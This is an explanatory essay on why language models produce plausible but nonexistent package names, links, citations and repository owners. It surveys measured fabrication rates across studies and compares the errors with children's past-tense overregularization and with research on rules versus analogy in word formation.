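# Why language models produce plausible but nonexistent names, links and identifiers

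## What fabricated names and links are, and how common they are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes produce software package names, web addresses, scholarly references or database codes that have the right form but refer to nothing. An identifier is any string meant to pick out one particular thing, so these are fabricated identifiers. Many researchers call them "hallucinated" packages, links and citations. They have offered four explanations: models may build names by rule when they fail to recall real ones, training may store rare facts too weakly, some fabrication may follow from the statistics of learning arbitrary facts, and training may reward guessing over admitting ignorance. All four can be true together, and researchers don't yet know how much each one explains.

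In a large test in April 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for a tool that draws a diagram of an existing database. It recommended a package called `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` and gave a link to its page. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found no such package on npm, the registry (authoritative list) of JavaScript packages. Real packages already use the `@dbml` prefix, so no outsider can register the name.

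In a June 2024 test, Nieman Lab, a publication on the news business, asked ChatGPT for the *Financial Times* story that broke the Wirecard fraud. ChatGPT named the right newspaper and gave a web address on the newspaper's site, with the usual `/content/` followed by a 36-character code starting `44dcb5d2`. The address led to an error page.

The scholarly case comes from the reference list of a paper at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. The entry gives three authors, the title "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", a real journal, a volume and a page range. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found no such article, and the entry's title links to a different paper, about text encoding. They caution that authors may copy a false entry from a citation database or a reference manager, so finding one in print does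 not prove that it came from a language model.

### How a model produces a name

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and an unusual name is normally split into several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (also called weights) after every prediction. Whatever the model retains about packages or papers from this stage is stored in those parameters. Producing a fact from them without looking anything up is called recall from weights.

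The program writes by sampling. It draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most probable tokens. In this basic loop, the program never checks a list of what exists or changes a token it has already written.

Another of Nieman Lab's tests shows what this does to a name. ChatGPT had correctly credited *The Atlantic* with the first report on Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers used to train AI, and then supplied this path on the magazine's site:

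`technology/archive/2023/09/books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement/675324`

The actual path of one of the articles is:

`technology/archive/2023/09/books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement/675363`

The two addresses have the same section, year, month and first word of the title. Once the model has written "dataset" instead of "database", it can no longer produce the real address. The next tokens are still easy to predict, because the story is about AI and copyright infringement and because addresses on this site end in a six-digit number. The first four digits of that number also match the real address.

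In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, the security researcher Joseph Spracklen says that models can "pin themselves in a corner" when generating package names. Because the list of packages is finite, a model can choose early tokens that no valid name continues. It can't express uncertainty at that point, so it completes the name anyway. This explains why the model finishes a false name after a bad start, but not why the bad start was often likely. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had each produced a false package name and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An unlucky draw could explain the names that never came back, but the model must assign a high probability to those that came back every time.

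### Three kinds of error, and links that have died

Fabrication is only one way an identifier can be wrong. The thing it refers to may not exist, it may exist but some of the details given for it may be false, or the identifier may lead to something else that is real.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply missing references and found all of these. Most answers named papers that no index contains. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the coauthors were invented. One model gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular fat tissue, but the identifier it gave from PubMed, the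 main index of biomedical literature, belonged to an orthodontics paper.

Ansari did a small hand count of 100 false references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications, 27 as partly corrupted and 4 as carrying a hijacked identifier.

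Whether a package exists also depends on the date. Anyone can register an unused name on npm or on PyPI, the registry for Python, so an attacker can collect names that models invent and publish malicious code under them, a practice known as slopsquatting. The invented name then refers to a real package, but the wrong one. Churilov therefore counts a name as fabricated if no package of that name existed when the model produced it. Of 2,282 such names, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. Python programs may also import a package under a different name from the one used to install it; for example, code that imports `sklearn` needs the package `scikit-learn`. A naive check reports such correct code as a fabrication, so Churilov removed the cases that a standard list of these pairs could identify.

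A dead link may be stale rather than fabricated, because real pages disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. When an address returns an error or fails to connect, they look for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the page once existed and they count the link as stale. If it holds none, they count the link as fabricated. Of the addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% failed to open, but only 3.5% had no archived copy. Four other OpenAI models gave no stale links, so all their dead links counted as fabricated under this test.

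Rao and colleagues seem too confident in describing their figures as lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied will be counted as fabricated once the page goes offline. The method also misses some fabricated links, because an address that redirects counts as live. *The Atlantic*'s site, for example, redirected the invented Books3 address to another story.

### Measured rates

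Fabricated package names have been studied the longest. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models, current in early 2024, write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and the other half were coding tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. Only about 7% of the output contained install commands, so the team also asked each model, twice per sample, which packages were necessary. They checked every name against lists from npm and PyPI. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source ones.

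Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, one answer per prompt, for 199,840 answers in total. In November 2026 Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods per registry, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. The share of package mentions that were fabricated ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures are from the fourth version of the paper and replace those in the first three, for which Churilov used outdated package lists and counted some correct import statements as errors.

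Together, the two studies suggest, on limited evidence, that commercial models' rates have barely changed in two years while open models have caught up. There is some support for the claim about open models: DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, has a rate of 4.80%, within the range of the closed models. But it is a single frontier model, whereas the open models of 2024 were small enough to run on ordinary hardware, and Churilov makes no claim about their present-day equivalents. The evidence on commercial models is weaker because the two studies gathered names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements and never asked a model to list what its code needed. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, and if newer models were trained on them, the 2026 rates are too low.

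The 3 to 13% that Rao and colleagues report for links comes from ten systems with web search, which answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The 13% is from Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes long reports with an average of 113 addresses per question. The other nine systems stay below 9%. All ten date from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and newer systems may well do better or worse. Rao and colleagues also tested 168,021 addresses from three models, including GPT-5.1, and 8.2% failed to open. But they took those addresses from the search tools' own records of sources, so that figure reflects dead links more than invented ones.

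Models fabricate references much more often when they recall them without searching. Topaz and colleagues took 69 biomedical passages, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it in full. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small Ministral 3B, and was 35.3% across the five models first released in 2026. The task was probably harder than everyday use, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference had itself been fabricated in the published article, so there was no original paper to recover. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models in four fields and found fabrication rates between 11.4% and 56.8%.

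The rate of fabricated references in papers differs from the rate in model output, because authors, moderators and reviewers can remove them before publication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some references have always failed to match any known work because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes. The team measured the rate of these unmatched references before language models came into wide use, and treated any later excess over that rate as the models' contribution. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

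From this they estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend through August continued to December. They consider the number conservative because it includes only titles that do not exist and excludes real works cited with incorrect details. The estimate is statistical, so it cannot be used to tell whether a particular reference is false. Sakai and colleagues, who checked suspect references by hand, found some supporting evidence in a narrower field. Among 17,842 papers at the main computational linguistics conferences, the number with at least one nonexistent reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Review catches few fabricated references, as Zhao and colleagues found when they compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with the journal versions, where 85.3% of the fabrications remained.

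### Why the rates do not compare

Comparing these numbers can't show that models fabricate package names a tenth as often as references, because of how the studies were designed.

| Work | What the percentage counts | Origin of the text | Web search | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | package names | coding tasks, plus requests to list packages | no | 5.2% commercial, 21.7% open-source |
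| Churilov | package mentions | the same coding tasks | no | 3.6–5.0% |
| Rao and colleagues | web addresses | research questions | yes | 3–13% |
| Topaz and colleagues | responses, refusals included | one missing biomedical reference | no | 10.2–98.4% |
| Naser | references | requests for reading on a topic | no | 11.4–56.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | references in papers | authors, with or without AI | unknown | about 0.2–1.9% |

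Changing only the unit in which fabrications are counted can reverse a ranking of models. In Churilov's data, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of the five models per package mention, 5.02%, and the lowest per generation, 2.15%. The main reason is that it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an empty answer contains no false package. Refusals lower the rate for references in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8's rate is as low as 10.2% partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests; 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. For links, Search Engine Journal reports that 1% of the ChatGPT addresses people clicked on led to missing pages, against 2.38% of all the addresses ChatGPT mentioned. These numbers come from *New Study*, an analysis by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, and neither measures only invented links, because the dead addresses include pages that once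 existed.

Prompts differ in how strongly they call for an identifier. A coding task can often be solved with famous packages or none, while a model asked for one complete reference must either supply it or refuse. When Naser gave models the same topics without asking for sources, as a control, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. This shows what leads models to cite, but not why the citations are false, so it does not fully support Naser's conclusion that the prompt induces the fabrication. Wording also matters, as all ten models fabricated more when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, at overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both rates exceed the 42% that Naser's own counts give for the whole collection, so the direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size.

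Search changes the task from recalling an identifier to copying one that a tool has just returned. In a medical study by Wu and colleagues, which Rao and colleagues cite, models without web access gave valid addresses only 40 to 70% of the time. Nonexistence is also harder to prove for some items than for others, because a package registry is complete by definition, while a bibliographic index or web archive can omit things that are real.

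Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in three of these studies. Its fabrication rate per mention was the lowest of Churilov's five models, at 3.63%, and the highest of Naser's ten, at 56.8%. Topaz and colleagues found that it was one of only two models that declined a substantial share of requests, 14.9%. These figures don't show whether package names are easier to remember than references or whether the coding prompts gave the model fewer chances to invent them. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes the kind of identifier while keeping the model, the prompt and the method of checking the same.

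## How people and models form words they have never met

The idea that models build names by rule when memory fails has a close precedent in the study of language. According to the best-known account, a child who says "goed" adds the regular ending because the stored exception, "went", did not come to mind. Linguists and psychologists have disputed this account for decades, and researchers now test language models with some of the same methods.

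### Possible words and actual words

Linguists call a pattern of word formation productive when speakers extend it freely to new words. English speakers can add *-ness* to almost any adjective, but they no longer make nouns with the *-th* of "warmth". Productivity is a matter of degree, and Harald Baayen's measure of it relies on words that occur only once in a large body of text.

A correct plural such as "witches" doesn't prove that a child knows the rule for plurals, because the child may have memorized the word. Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, therefore used invented words. One of the 27 picture cards showed a birdlike animal called a wug, then a pair of them, and the child had to complete a sentence about the pair. All twelve adults said "wugs", as did 76% of the preschoolers and 97% of the first graders.

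Other items show that a memorized word can make a child seem to know a pattern. Among the first graders, 99% gave "glasses" as the plural of "glass", but only 39% gave "tasses" as the plural of the invented word "tass". Most of these children knew the real plural but could not extend its pattern to the invented word. When Berko asked for the past tense of "ring", a real irregular verb, no preschooler and only a quarter of the first graders said "rang".

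"Wugs" is a possible English word but not an actual one. In 1973 the linguist Morris Halle asked how a grammar should treat such gaps. English has "arrival" and "derivation" but not "derival" or "arrivation", though its rules would allow those too. In Halle's account, the rules generate every possible word and a filter marks the ones speakers do not use.

Aronoff's *Word formation in generative grammar* (1976) explained some of the gaps by blocking, in which an existing word prevents the formation of a new one with the same meaning. English has "curiosity" from "curious" but no "gloriosity" from "glorious", because "glory" already has that meaning. "Gloriousness" is still acceptable because, on this account, speakers store nouns in *-ity* individually but make nouns in *-ness* as they need them, and blocking affects only words that would have to be stored. Embick and Marantz (2008) write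 that Aronoff's blocking involves "listedness or irregularity".

People cannot always tell whether a word is an actual word or only a possible one. Booij (1987) argues that the distinction still matters, and cites van Marle and Koefoed's observation that speakers feel they are expanding the language when they form a new word but not when they form a new sentence.

A fabricated package name is likewise a possible name that is not an actual one. But a speaker who coins a noun in *-ness* has made a usable word, because listeners can usually work out what it means. A new package name installs nothing until somebody registers it. The registry determines exactly which package names exist, and a language has no equivalent for its words.

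### Why children say "goed"

English has about 180 irregular verbs, and adding *-ed* to one of them, as in "goed" or "breaked", is called overregularization. Children do not hear these forms from their parents, so they must produce them by extending the regular pattern.

For a long time researchers collected overregularization errors without counting the correct forms. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues counted both in *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), which covers 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children. An earlier version, *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), covers 69 children and gives the method and each child's figures. The team used a program to extract irregular past forms and words ending in *-ed* from transcripts of spontaneous speech in CHILDES, a shared archive. The overregularization rate is the number of overregularized forms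 divided by the total of overregularized and correct irregular past forms. A bare verb, as in "Yesterday I come", counts as neither.

The median rate was only 2.5%. Among the 25 children with individual transcripts in the earlier version, three exceeded 8%, and one of them, a boy named Abe, reached 23%. The children whom the team could follow over time did not go through a short phase of constant error that was hidden by the low averages. Another boy, Adam, had a rate of 6% in his worst month, and even Abe's rate in his worst month was about 50%.

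Marcus and colleagues confirmed that children use irregular past tenses correctly before they start making errors such as "goed". They found no period in which the errors took over, contrary to the U-shaped course described in textbooks, in which children first say "went", then replace it with "goed", and finally return to "went". One child, Adam, produced 424 correct irregular forms before his first error, at two years and eleven months. If his error rate had been constant throughout, a run that long would have had less than one chance in a thousand. Of the 23 verbs he overregularized, he had used 15 correctly before. The early transcripts of another child, Sarah, give equally strong evidence, while those of three others are too short to be conclusive.

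Children mostly make mistakes on verbs whose past forms they seldom hear. Across 18 children, the more often parents used an irregular past form, the less often children overregularized the verb (a correlation of −0.55). The correlation was negative for each of the 18 and for another child, Abe.

The team's explanation is that children store irregular forms in memory and also have a rule that can add *-ed* to any verb. Retrieving a stored form blocks the rule, but when retrieval fails, the rule applies and the child says "goed". Adults are in the same position with rare verbs. The past tense of "shend", an old verb meaning to shame, is "shent", but someone who has never heard "shent" can only say "shended".

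Failing to retrieve a past-tense form isn't enough to cause these errors, because a child could also leave the verb as it is. The errors begin at about the age when children stop saying things like "Yesterday I walk" and mark the past tense reliably. They have to come up with a form to fill a gap in memory only after that point.

The account predicts that the errors will fade gradually as memory grows stronger, without correction from parents. When Abe told his father "I writed on it", his father replied to the remark without correcting the verb. Marcus's *Why do children say "breaked"?* gives error rates of 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first graders and 1% for fourth graders. Adults make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities.

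Children overregularize much more often when an experimenter supplies a verb and asks for its past tense. In one such study, five- and six-year-olds did so 49% of the time. Marcus and colleagues suggest that hearing the plain verb makes the rule easier to apply, and they found some support in Abe's conversations. An adult had just used the plain verb before 10.4% of his errors but only 4.4% of his correct forms. So how a question is asked can change the error rate even when the speaker's memory stays the same.

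### The dispute over sampling

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, accepted that the overall rates of overregularization were low but argued that they proved little. The recordings of Adam averaged about 45 minutes a week, probably about a fiftieth of what he said. The pooled rate also gives most weight to a few very common verbs. Of Abe's 2,187 irregular past forms, for example, 280 were of "say", which he almost never got wrong.

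Maratsos defended a competition account, in which a child at first accepts both "saw" and "seed" and drops "seed" only after hearing "saw" many times. For a common verb this might take a few weeks, and a researcher who records a fiftieth of the child's speech could miss the errors. Both accounts therefore predict low overall error rates. The difference should appear in less common verbs, where the two forms would compete for longer.

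Adam's overall rate in this reanalysis was 3.6%, but *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (Maslen, Theakston and colleagues, 2004) reports that it was 54% for verbs he produced fewer than ten times in the recordings. The 1992 team had excluded such verbs from some analyses because a single error changes the rate so much. Maratsos replied that grouping the verbs together removes most of that problem.

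Maslen and colleagues collected denser evidence from one boy, whom they call Brian. They recorded 330 hours of his conversation with his mother, from when he was two until he was almost four, and estimate that this captured 8 to 10% of his speech over that period. His overall rate was 7.81%, but it reached 43.5% in one set of recordings shortly before his third birthday. Verbs he used fewer than ten times had an average rate of 23.1%, compared with 1.85% for verbs he used at least 100 times.

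The errors also persisted for longer than weak memory alone would suggest. Brian had used "came" correctly 18 times in the recordings before he first got it wrong, and he kept getting it wrong at times for almost a year. His mother used it 898 times over the two years, so he probably heard it thousands of times. Ten of his eleven errors with "drive" were "droved", which contains the irregular form that should have blocked the rule. Marcus and colleagues explained errors of this kind by proposing that the child retrieves "drove" without the information that it is a past tense. That works for an occasional slip but is less convincing for an error repeated ten times.

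These results come from one child, and they cast more doubt on blocking as an automatic switch than on the role of memory. In Brian's speech, too, the verbs he heard most often were the ones he overregularized least. Both sides agree that a regular form is more likely to replace an exception the speaker has rarely met.

### How many exceptions a rule can bear

Neither account explains why *-ed* becomes a general rule in the first place, when so many of the commonest verbs are exceptions to it. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed a numerical limit, the tolerance principle. If a rule could apply to N items that a learner knows, and e of them are exceptions, the rule is productive as long as

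e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 100, ln N is about 4.61 and the limit is 21.7, so the rule can bear 21 exceptions but not 22. The permitted share shrinks as the vocabulary grows. It is 4 out of 10 items, but only 144 out of 1,000.

Yang derives the limit by comparing how long two ways of finding a word would take. Without a rule, the speaker searches a list of all N words, starting with the most frequent. With a rule, the speaker searches a list of the e exceptions and applies the rule if the word is not there, so every regular word takes e steps.

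Yang assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Searching the full list then takes an average of N / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N) steps, or roughly N / ln N. With a rule, the average is close to e steps if the exceptions are few, because most words are then regular. The rule therefore saves time when e is below about N / ln N. This limit is approximate, and the exact sums for N = 100 give 23.

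The main criticism is that the answer depends on which words one counts. Marcus and colleagues estimated that Adam had 136 regular and 82 irregular verbs in the month before his first overregularization. The principle allows only 40 exceptions among 218 verbs, so *-ed* should not yet have been productive. By the end of the recordings, when Adam was five, they estimated that he had 213 regular and 87 irregular verbs. The irregular verbs still exceeded the limit, which was then 52, although he had been overregularizing for more than two years.

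A defender of the principle can reply that recordings miss many rare verbs, which are mostly regular, and that Adam's real vocabulary was large enough. This may well be true, but the test then depends on a vocabulary size that nobody observed. It is also far from certain that people search their memory one word at a time.

### Rules or analogy

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a program could overregularize without containing any rule. Their neural network had one layer of units for the sounds of a verb and another for the sounds of its past tense. After each attempt, the program compared its output with the correct form and adjusted the connections between the layers. The researchers first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, which made the set about 80% regular. The network learned the first ten verbs correctly,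 began to overregularize the irregular ones once training included many regular verbs, and later recovered.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that children's vocabularies do not change in this way. In the samples they examined, about half of the children's verbs were regular before, during and after the first errors. The network also got a third of the regular verbs it had not seen in training wrong, and gave no output for "jump" and "pump". Children, by contrast, readily inflect verbs they have made up. Abe, for example, said "eat lunched" and "bonked".

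Pinker argues in *Words and Rules* that people form words using two mechanisms, an associative memory for stored words and rules that manipulate symbols. Marcus and colleagues had tested this division by looking at verbs that sound alike. Children were less likely to overregularize irregular verbs that had similar irregular neighbors, such as "sting" and "swing". Regular neighbors had no detectable effect, as one would expect if speakers don't store regular forms. However, even the effect of irregular neighbors was very weak, with an average correlation of −0.08, and the data for both comparisons came from ten children, so the study could easily have missed an effect of regular neighbors.

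Later networks no longer depended on a sudden change in the training set. In *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, for example, Plunkett used a three-layer network and varied the size of each verb class and the frequency of its members.

Brian's speech also gives some support to explanations based on frequency. Regular nouns outnumbered irregular ones by at least 20 to 1 in what he heard, and his first noun errors, such as "mans", came three months before his first verb errors. He began to overregularize verbs steadily just after regular verbs had overtaken irregular ones in his own speech. The 1992 study, which had much sparser recordings but more than one child, found no such link between the errors and the number of regular verbs.

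In 2003 Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes tested a rule-based model and an analogical model against people's judgments of invented verbs. Their rule-learning program starts from individual pairs of words and merges those that share sounds and undergo the same change, producing many rules, some broader than others. It scores each rule for reliability and applies the most reliable one that fits the new word. The program matched people's judgments better than the analogical model did.

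The result did not fully support Pinker either, because people's ratings depended on more than one general rule for *-ed*. They rated regular past tenses higher when the invented verb sounded like a group of real verbs that are always regular, such as those ending in *f* or *sh*. A program can therefore use rules and still be sensitive to similarity, which makes the two mechanisms harder to distinguish by behavior alone.

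### What language models do with invented words

Language models form new words. The RAVEN study found words in GPT-2's output that were not in its training text. But a correct new form does not show how the model produced it. A model would give "ricked" as the past tense of the invented verb "rick" whether it applied a rule or compared "rick" with thousands of verbs that take *-ed*.

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a pattern on which the two can disagree. Adding *-ity* or *-ness* turns an English adjective into a noun. Adjectives ending in *-able* strongly favor *-ity*, as in "availability", and those ending in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either suffix.

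The team studied GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile, is public. They trained two much simpler programs on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile so that all three had the same evidence. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other was an analogical model that stores every example, compares a new adjective with all of them, and chooses the ending whose examples are more similar in total. Each program had one version that counted every distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence, which gave common words more weight.

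They then generated 50 invented adjectives for each ending, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive", and made sure that neither these nor the nouns formed from them appeared in the Pile. Using twelve different prompts, they checked which of the two possible nouns GPT-J gave the higher probability. This is how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J:

| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, all occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, all occurrences |
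|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings cannot distinguish between the explanations, because all four versions make identical predictions for them. On the variable endings, the analogical model that counts occurrences comes closest to GPT-J. For example, most nouns formed from adjectives similar to the invented "pepulative" end in *-ity*, and the rule learner chose that ending. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the analogical model that counts occurrences chose *-ness*, as did GPT-J.

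Analogy has a small advantage, but for *-ive* its lead over the rule learner that counts occurrences is not statistically significant. Even the best program's predictions differ from GPT-J's output on about three in ten of the variable words, which leaves much of the model's behavior unexplained.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked whether GPT-J might use rules for the regular endings and analogy for the rest, as Pinker's account would suggest. They took real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile and measured how strongly GPT-J favored that noun over the absent one. The preference was stronger for frequent nouns with every ending they tested, including the most regular ones. If GPT-J formed nouns such as "selfishness" by a general rule, the noun's frequency should have made no difference.

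They conclude that GPT-J uses no rule for any of these endings, but the evidence doesn't quite support that. It does count against the idea that GPT-J forms every regular noun from scratch and stores none of them. However, a model that had a rule and also remembered the common words it produces would show the same effect of frequency.

The language models differ most clearly from people in that they are also influenced by how often each word occurs, whereas people seem to go by how many words follow a pattern. The team asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The analogical model that counts each distinct word once matched the majority choice most often, on 76% of the *-ive* words and 64% of the *-ous* words. GPT-J matched it on 63.2% and 50.3%, and GPT-4 on 44% and 40%. If frequency affects package names in the same way, a model's false names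 should resemble the few real packages that people mention constantly, more than patterns shared by many obscure ones.

A related test used real but rare words. People find a word such as "precancellation" more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognize its parts. GPT-J, however, assigned slightly lower probabilities to rare words with recognizable parts than to rare words without them.

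The study is limited because it covers only two English suffixes and GPT-J dates from 2021. GPT-4 is newer, but the team could not obtain its probabilities and had to prompt it to choose a noun, so its results are not strictly comparable with GPT-J's. The main comparison also requires a model's training text, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not publish.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models rules for fictional languages, described in plain English without any examples to imitate. They chose features that conflict with the usual patterns of written text and collected 50 outputs per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

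Analogy with stored words cannot easily explain those successes, because the correct answers looked unlike ordinary text. Zimmerman and colleagues add that how plausible an answer looked on the surface still strongly constrained what the models wrote. Their results are also compatible with the analogical account of GPT-J, because following a rule stated in the prompt is a different task from inferring one from training text. A model that can do the first may still form new nouns, or package names, by analogy with those it has seen.

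## The view that models build names by rule when memory fails

A child who says "goed" knows the regular past-tense ending but can't recall the exception. Language models may fabricate identifiers in the same way. On this view, a naming convention is a rule that can be applied to new cases, like *-ed*, and a real name that departs from it is a stored exception, like "went". If training stored the real name strongly enough, the model recalls it, which blocks the rule. Otherwise, the model builds a name that follows the convention but is wrong.

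Pretraining would favor such conventions, because a model constantly has to predict names it has never seen. The documentation for a Python library, for example, is often at an address made of the library's name followed by `.readthedocs.io`. A model that has learned this pattern will predict many addresses correctly, even for libraries that its training text barely mentions, but it will also produce false addresses for libraries whose documentation is elsewhere. On this view, fabrication is a side effect of an ability that is usually helpful.

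The view can also explain why the model writes a name instead of leaving a gap. Children start saying "goed" only once they need a form for every past-tense verb. Similarly, a model that has begun writing an install command needs to supply a package name, because the command always requires one.

A model could build package names by analogy with names it has stored, rather than by a strict rule. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J's new nouns fit analogy with stored words slightly better than they fit rules. Either way, the false name would look regular, and strong recall of the real name would prevent it.

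### Where the view comes from

No researcher seems to have stated the whole view in print. It combines linguistic work on overregularization with remarks by language model researchers about particular errors.

Churilov comes closest to this view when explaining why different models invent the same package names. One of the two causes Churilov suggests is "overgeneralized naming conventions". Programmers who use Ember, a JavaScript framework, import some of its features under names such as `@ember/service`. Names of this form usually belong to packages on npm, so models tell people to install `@ember/service`. No such package exists, because Ember ships these modules inside its main package. On this explanation, the model applies a convention to an exception, as a child does when saying "goed". But copying would give the same result, because the name appears in a great deal of correct code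 and a model could move it from an import statement to an install command without having learned any convention.

Models make a similar mistake in the programming language Rust, where programmers install crates that contain modules. They often write the name of a module, such as `thread`, where Rust expects a crate. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, suggest that models "may overgeneralize import conventions" from languages such as Python, where the two look alike. They did not test this, and their counts provide little evidence about it, because nearly half of the names they count as false are real modules. Other names they counted as false, such as `tu32` and `thashset`, look like ordinary Rust types with a stray *t* added by the extraction program.

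Gary Marcus, who led the 1992 study of overregularization, is now one of the best-known skeptics of generative AI, according to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus observes that models get the structure of academic references right but often make up the titles, page numbers and journals. In *Humans versus Machines*, he writes that "the very process that LLMs use to generalize also creates hallucinations". This is the view's central idea, but Marcus does not mention "goed" in either essay and attributes the errors of people and models to different processes. A defender of the view can accept this, since different processes may produce the same pattern of errors.

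*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a more formal version of this idea, describing some false answers as over-generalization. When one pattern is far more common than another in the training text, it can suppress the rarer one. In the experiments, the rate of false answers rose with this imbalance. It also rose with a measure of how much different training examples push the model's parameters in the same direction, a property that normally goes with better generalization. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), reports that models can give such answers even when all their training text is true. If names behave the same way, a model could invent ones that follow the usual pattern without having read a false one, but this is an extrapolation because neither paper singles out naming conventions.

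### Guessing the owner of a repository

The clearest measurement comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each project there has a repository, whose address consists of the owner's account name and the repository's name, as in `vinta/awesome-python`, a popular list of Python tools. People tend to remember the repository's name and forget the owner's, so they may leave a model to supply the owner.

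In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ten popular repositories created in 2025 and five created between 2013 and 2018. They gave each model only a repository's name and asked for a command to clone it (download a copy). They made each request 100 times per model, for 9,000 queries in all, without web search. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of queries on the recent repositories and 0.9% on the old ones. A common wrong answer used the repository's name as the owner's name.

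| Models | Wrong owner, recent repositories | Wrong owner, old repositories | Owner repeats the repository's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 100% and 100% | 1.8% and 3.9% | 15–38% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 99.9% and 85.7% | 0% and 0% | 46–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 96.5% and 72.3% | 0% and 0% | 10–16% |

The last column covers the recent repositories and gives the range for each model family.

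Another repository, which the team studied separately, illustrates the process step by step. `librepods` is a program that lets Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices, and its owner is `kavishdevar`. The model begins with `git clone https://github.com/`, which is the same for every GitHub repository, and must then produce an owner. If training had stored `kavishdevar` together with `librepods`, the right tokens would have a high probability. Without that memory, the model cannot work out the owner's name, because it has nothing to do with the project.

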